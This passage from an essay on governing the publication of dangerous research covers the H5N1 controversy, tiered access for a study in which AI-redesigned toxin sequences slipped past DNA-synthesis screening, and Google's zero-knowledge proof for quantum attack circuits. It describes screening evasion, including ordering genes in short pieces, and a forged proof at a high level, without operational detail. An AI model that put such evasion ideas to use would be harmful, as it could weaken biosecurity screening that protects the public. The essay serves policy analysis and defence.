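In autumn 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both manuscripts, one submitted to Science by Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and the other to Nature by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain, but it feared that the details would let others build such a virus. It therefore advised the journals to publish the papers without those details. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse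 its stance*, only selected scientists would have received the full information. The advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that both journals held the papers back.

The plan required a secure way to share the details with people who needed them, but none existed. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened experts in Geneva. According to Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the 22 experts disagreed with the American board and favoured full publication. The two research groups presented unpublished data at the meeting and then revised their papers.

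The board met again in March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarification (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not help anyone do harm in the near term. They also thought the data could improve the monitoring of wild strains, and that censoring it could damage international cooperation. The minority concluded that the viruses did spread through the air and seemed as lethal as the original strain, and they considered the paper "immediately and directly enabling".

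Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May. Science published Fouchier's in June, in a free special issue, according to the blog emptywheel (2012). The blog called the board's fears unfounded, but nobody could have known that within days of publication. No misuse of either paper has come to light since, but even that is weak evidence about a rare event.

At least a third of the board misjudged how enabling Fouchier's paper was, whichever side was right. Its members had two days to consider two papers, and they could question the researchers and hear a classified briefing. AI reviewers would usually have less time and less information. They may also find it harder to identify which papers need review, because a new training method can look like hundreds of others, whereas a virus altered to spread through the air is an obvious candidate.

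Reviewers of AI papers also disagree about scientific quality, which they judge far more often than danger. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. There is no reason to expect reviewers to agree more about danger.

A laboratory could test its reviewers by mixing invented papers that specialists agree would be dangerous in with real submissions, and counting how many the reviewers stop. The share they stop would estimate c for dangers that somebody has already imagined, but not for new ones.

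### Matching the rule to the result

Reviewers who are worried about a paper have more options than publishing it in full or suppressing it.

| Rule | How it limits harm | Main cost | How it can fail | Results it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulating a draft first | A few readers look for dangers the author missed | A short delay | Readers share the author's blind spots, or somebody leaks the draft | General findings with unclear uses |
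| Fixed delay | Defenders get a head start | Benefits arrive late | Repairs take too long, or a rival publishes | Flaws that somebody can repair by a known date |
| Staged release | Developers see how people misuse a weaker version before releasing a stronger one | Users wait for the best version | Rare harms do not appear between stages | Models whose likely misuse is frequent and visible |
| Tiered access | Only people who pass a check see the sensitive details | Somebody has to run the checks, and outsiders lose access | An approved person leaks the details, or similar tools are public | Details that a small, identifiable group of defenders needs |
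| Results without methods | People learn of a danger but not how to cause it | Others cannot build on the work | The result tells rivals what to try | Warnings that people can act on without the method |
| Not doing the work | The dangerous knowledge does not exist | All the benefits, including better defences | Somebody else does it | Results with small benefits and no plausible defence |

Circulating drafts and tiered access depend on readers keeping a secret. If each of 10 readers has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 50 readers, that chance is about 39%. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a trusted circle for interpretability findings, and this risk is a reason to keep that circle very small when a leak could be catastrophic.

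Staged release is poorly suited to rare harm, because it depends on problems appearing before the full release. OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 could have revealed widespread spam. But if a model leads to a severe incident once every ten years on average, there is a 93% chance that nine months will pass without one. The developer would then release the full model having learned almost nothing about its most serious risk.

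A decision not to do dangerous research has to come early. In 2012, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) stressed that institutions should identify such research near the start of a project, not when a manuscript is ready. By then the researchers know the result, and the data exists and could be stolen. But an AI laboratory often cannot tell at the start whether a project will produce anything dangerous. It could set a checkpoint after early experiments and stop for a review if they show an unexpected ability.

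### Tiered access in biology

In 2012 the board had no secure way to share details. One now exists on a small scale, and Science used it in 2025 for a paper by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is requesting part of a known toxin or virus. The software mostly looks for similar sequences, but AI tools can change a protein's sequence a great deal while preserving its shape and perhaps its function. In 2023 Wittmann, Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief scientific officer) and the biochemist David Baker tried this with the poison ricin. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences they sent to four DNA companies passed the screening, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). A biosecurity official at the US National Security Council saw an early version of their paper and advised them not to distribute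 it.

The team worked with the makers of the screening software to improve it before publication. Science rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce. The team had wanted to stop criminals from reproducing the work, so the rejection did not surprise Horvitz. The Tech reports that he then endowed a nonprofit group to decide how much of the sensitive material to share with each person. Science had not used this kind of tiered access before.

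The improved software has performed well so far. A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a customer could avoid detection by ordering a redesigned gene in short pieces. Two of the four improved tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the earlier ones. The team again withheld the supporting data as a possible information hazard, but anyone can apply for it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva.

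It is hard to say how much the restricted access contributed to this outcome. The improved software would probably have prevented most of the harm even if the data had been public. An experiment with harmless proteins also suggested that current design tools may be unable to make proteins that both work and escape the improved software. But Wittmann and colleagues warn that better design tools could make this kind of screening ineffective. The withheld data might then matter more.

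Tiered access fitted this case because screening companies are few and easy to identify. It is less effective when similar tools are freely available. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, and that eight of the 13 tools one investigation rated high-risk were open-source. Some developers now restrict new systems from the start. NTI's *Risky Business* mentions trusted-user programmes for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model and Anthropic's Claude Science.

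Tiered access would be harder to use for a new way to train AI models. Competing developers would have the best reason to ask for the method, and no small group of defenders could use it to protect everyone else.

In the 1,000-paper example, tiered access is better than complete withholding when reviewers raise many false alarms, and worse when they are usually right. Suppose tiered access preserves 80% of the benefit that withholding would lose, but prevents only 90% of the harm that withholding would prevent. If withholding would stop half the disasters and lose 5% of the benefit, switching to tiered access lowers the total from +415 to +374. If withholding would stop as many disasters but lose 20% of the benefit, switching raises the total from +191 to +329. The two rules are equally good when reviewers wrongly withhold about 8% of the benefit.

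### Proving a claim without revealing the method

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group announced that, by its estimate, a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic units) could break the encryption behind Bitcoin and Ethereum in minutes (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). This is nearly 20 times fewer qubits than in earlier estimates, though still far more than any existing machine has.

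Google published the estimates but withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would carry out. Babbush and colleagues argued that people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack will put off replacing their encryption, whereas the circuits would mainly help an attacker. But a claim without evidence could damage a currency, since its value depends on public confidence. So they supported the claim with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

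To make the proof, Google wrote a program that runs a circuit on about 9,000 inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and the most resource-intensive operations. It ran the program on its secret circuits and published cryptographic evidence that the circuits had passed with the stated counts. The program derived the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply choose easy ones. The proof covered only the step of the attack that needs the most computation, but the resources needed for the whole attack can be worked out fairly directly from that step.

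In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the US government beforehand, and they urged other research teams to do the same. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of Google's paper, expected secrecy to spread. Realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes his advice to assume that "state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored".

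Outsiders matched the result within months. In June, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, openly described circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the most demanding operations. Then more than a hundred people and their AI agents took part in an open competition to improve such circuits. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that by 26 July the best entry's number of qubits multiplied by its number of demanding operations was more than 50% below Google's, but they caution that the circuits are not exactly comparable. Drake co-authored this paper too.

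Withholding the circuits therefore gave Google a lead of only two to four months. The announcement may have shortened that lead by showing other researchers what was possible. Schrottenloher also relied on an idea that a Google author had helped publish earlier. However, no existing quantum computer could run the circuits, so their rediscovery did no immediate harm. People who use the threatened encryption still received a credible warning.

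Google compared its decision to responsible disclosure in computer security, where embargoes can be longer when a flaw is hard to fix. The security firm Trail of Bits replied in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that a zero-knowledge proof cannot replace eventual disclosure, because some defenders need the technical details. It described the usual practice as publishing full details 30 days after a fix becomes available. Tying publication to a fix is better than choosing a date in advance if nobody knows how long repairs will take. But no fix is coming for many AI methods, so delaying their publication only postpones the harm.

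AI companies could use zero-knowledge proofs to support some of their claims. For example, a laboratory could in principle prove that a secret model had reached a certain test score, which would help if companies agreed to limit such scores. But proving every step of a calculation takes far more computing than doing the calculation, so the method may be impractical for the largest models.

### Who should review?

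Authors know their work best and can review it without burdening anyone else, but they want to publish and may be more optimistic about the work than anyone else. A laboratory can review a project while it is under way, although commercial motives may affect its judgement, as the previous section described.

Conferences are independent of the laboratories. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement of broader impact with each paper, much as Hecht and colleagues had proposed. Of more than 9,000 submissions that year, it sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. It accepted others on condition that the authors improved their statements or removed a dataset or model. Researchers at Northwestern University analysed a sample of the statements and found that the statements often discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. In 2021 the conference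 replaced the separate statement with checklist questions.

These measures made thousands of researchers write about harm for the first time and led a few to change their papers. They do not appear to have stopped a result that could have contributed to a catastrophe, and they were not designed to. Many AI authors put their papers online before a conference reviews them, so a rejected paper is often already public.

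In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, recommended reviewing the consequences of research earlier. It wanted researchers to discuss those consequences openly, and research leaders to consider them early and praise people who identify possible harms. It also wanted conferences and journals to consider consequences during peer review and create a separate process for papers that carry particular risks. The recommendations were voluntary. The Partnership's 2023 guidance covered the release of AI models, and no successor for research papers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent equivalent is Google's appeal to other quantum researchers, but it covers one narrow field.

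Outside bodies such as the Geneva nonprofit can specialise in a few dangers and have less to gain from publication. But they need money, qualified staff and a reason for authors to consult them. Science could insist on an arrangement for the protein paper because the authors wanted to publish there, whereas a company that posts results on its own website has no such reason to consult an outside body.

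Governments have legal powers and secret intelligence that nobody else has. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his revised paper to Science. But a government controls only the researchers within its jurisdiction, and it may keep a result secret so that its own agencies can use it. Governments would probably serve best as second reviewers for a few subjects in which they already employ experts, such as code-breaking and biological weapons.

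When two panels review a paper, it matters whether either can withhold it alone or both must agree. Suppose each panel stops the disaster 50% of the time and wrongly withholds 5% of the benefit, and their mistakes are independent. If either panel can withhold a paper, they stop the disaster 75% of the time and lose about 10% of the benefit, for a total of about +844. If both must agree, they stop it only 25% of the time, and the total is about −15. A single objection should therefore be enough to withhold a paper when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit, but this rule would withhold too much if applied to ordinary papers.

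### Objections to restriction

The most common objection to restriction is that it delays useful work. In the example, permanently withholding the papers that provide 5% of the benefit reduces the total by about 74 points. If reviewers instead hold those papers for a year, and each loses a tenth of its value in that time, the reduction is only about 7 points.

Restriction may also favour incumbents. Google still has its circuits, and members of a trusted circle learn useful things before their competitors. An independent body could reduce this advantage by publishing its criteria, setting deadlines for its decisions and letting authors appeal. Such a body is harder to set up in AI than in biology, because many people qualified to judge a new method work for companies that would like to have it.

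Another objection is that a formal check can give false assurance. Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits forged a proof that passed Google's verification program, for a circuit that supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations. The firm had exploited mistakes in the program, which Google then corrected. Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Participants in the open competition found that they could make trivial changes to a circuit until it received favourable test inputs. Long and colleagues found that 19 of the 400 accepted changes they classified did nothing else useful. Outsiders could find both problems because the organisers had published the checking program. A laboratory that withholds a method should therefore publish as much as it safely can about how it checked the result.

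Secrecy also removes the scrutiny that finds errors and leads to improvements. The open competition improved on Google's figures in a few months, and outsiders could do the same for a secret safety method if it were published. A laboratory can show the method to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, as some companies already do, but a few chosen experts will probably miss things that a hundred strangers would have found. This loss may be acceptable for a paper that could contribute to a catastrophe, but it is a strong reason to restrict only a small number of papers.
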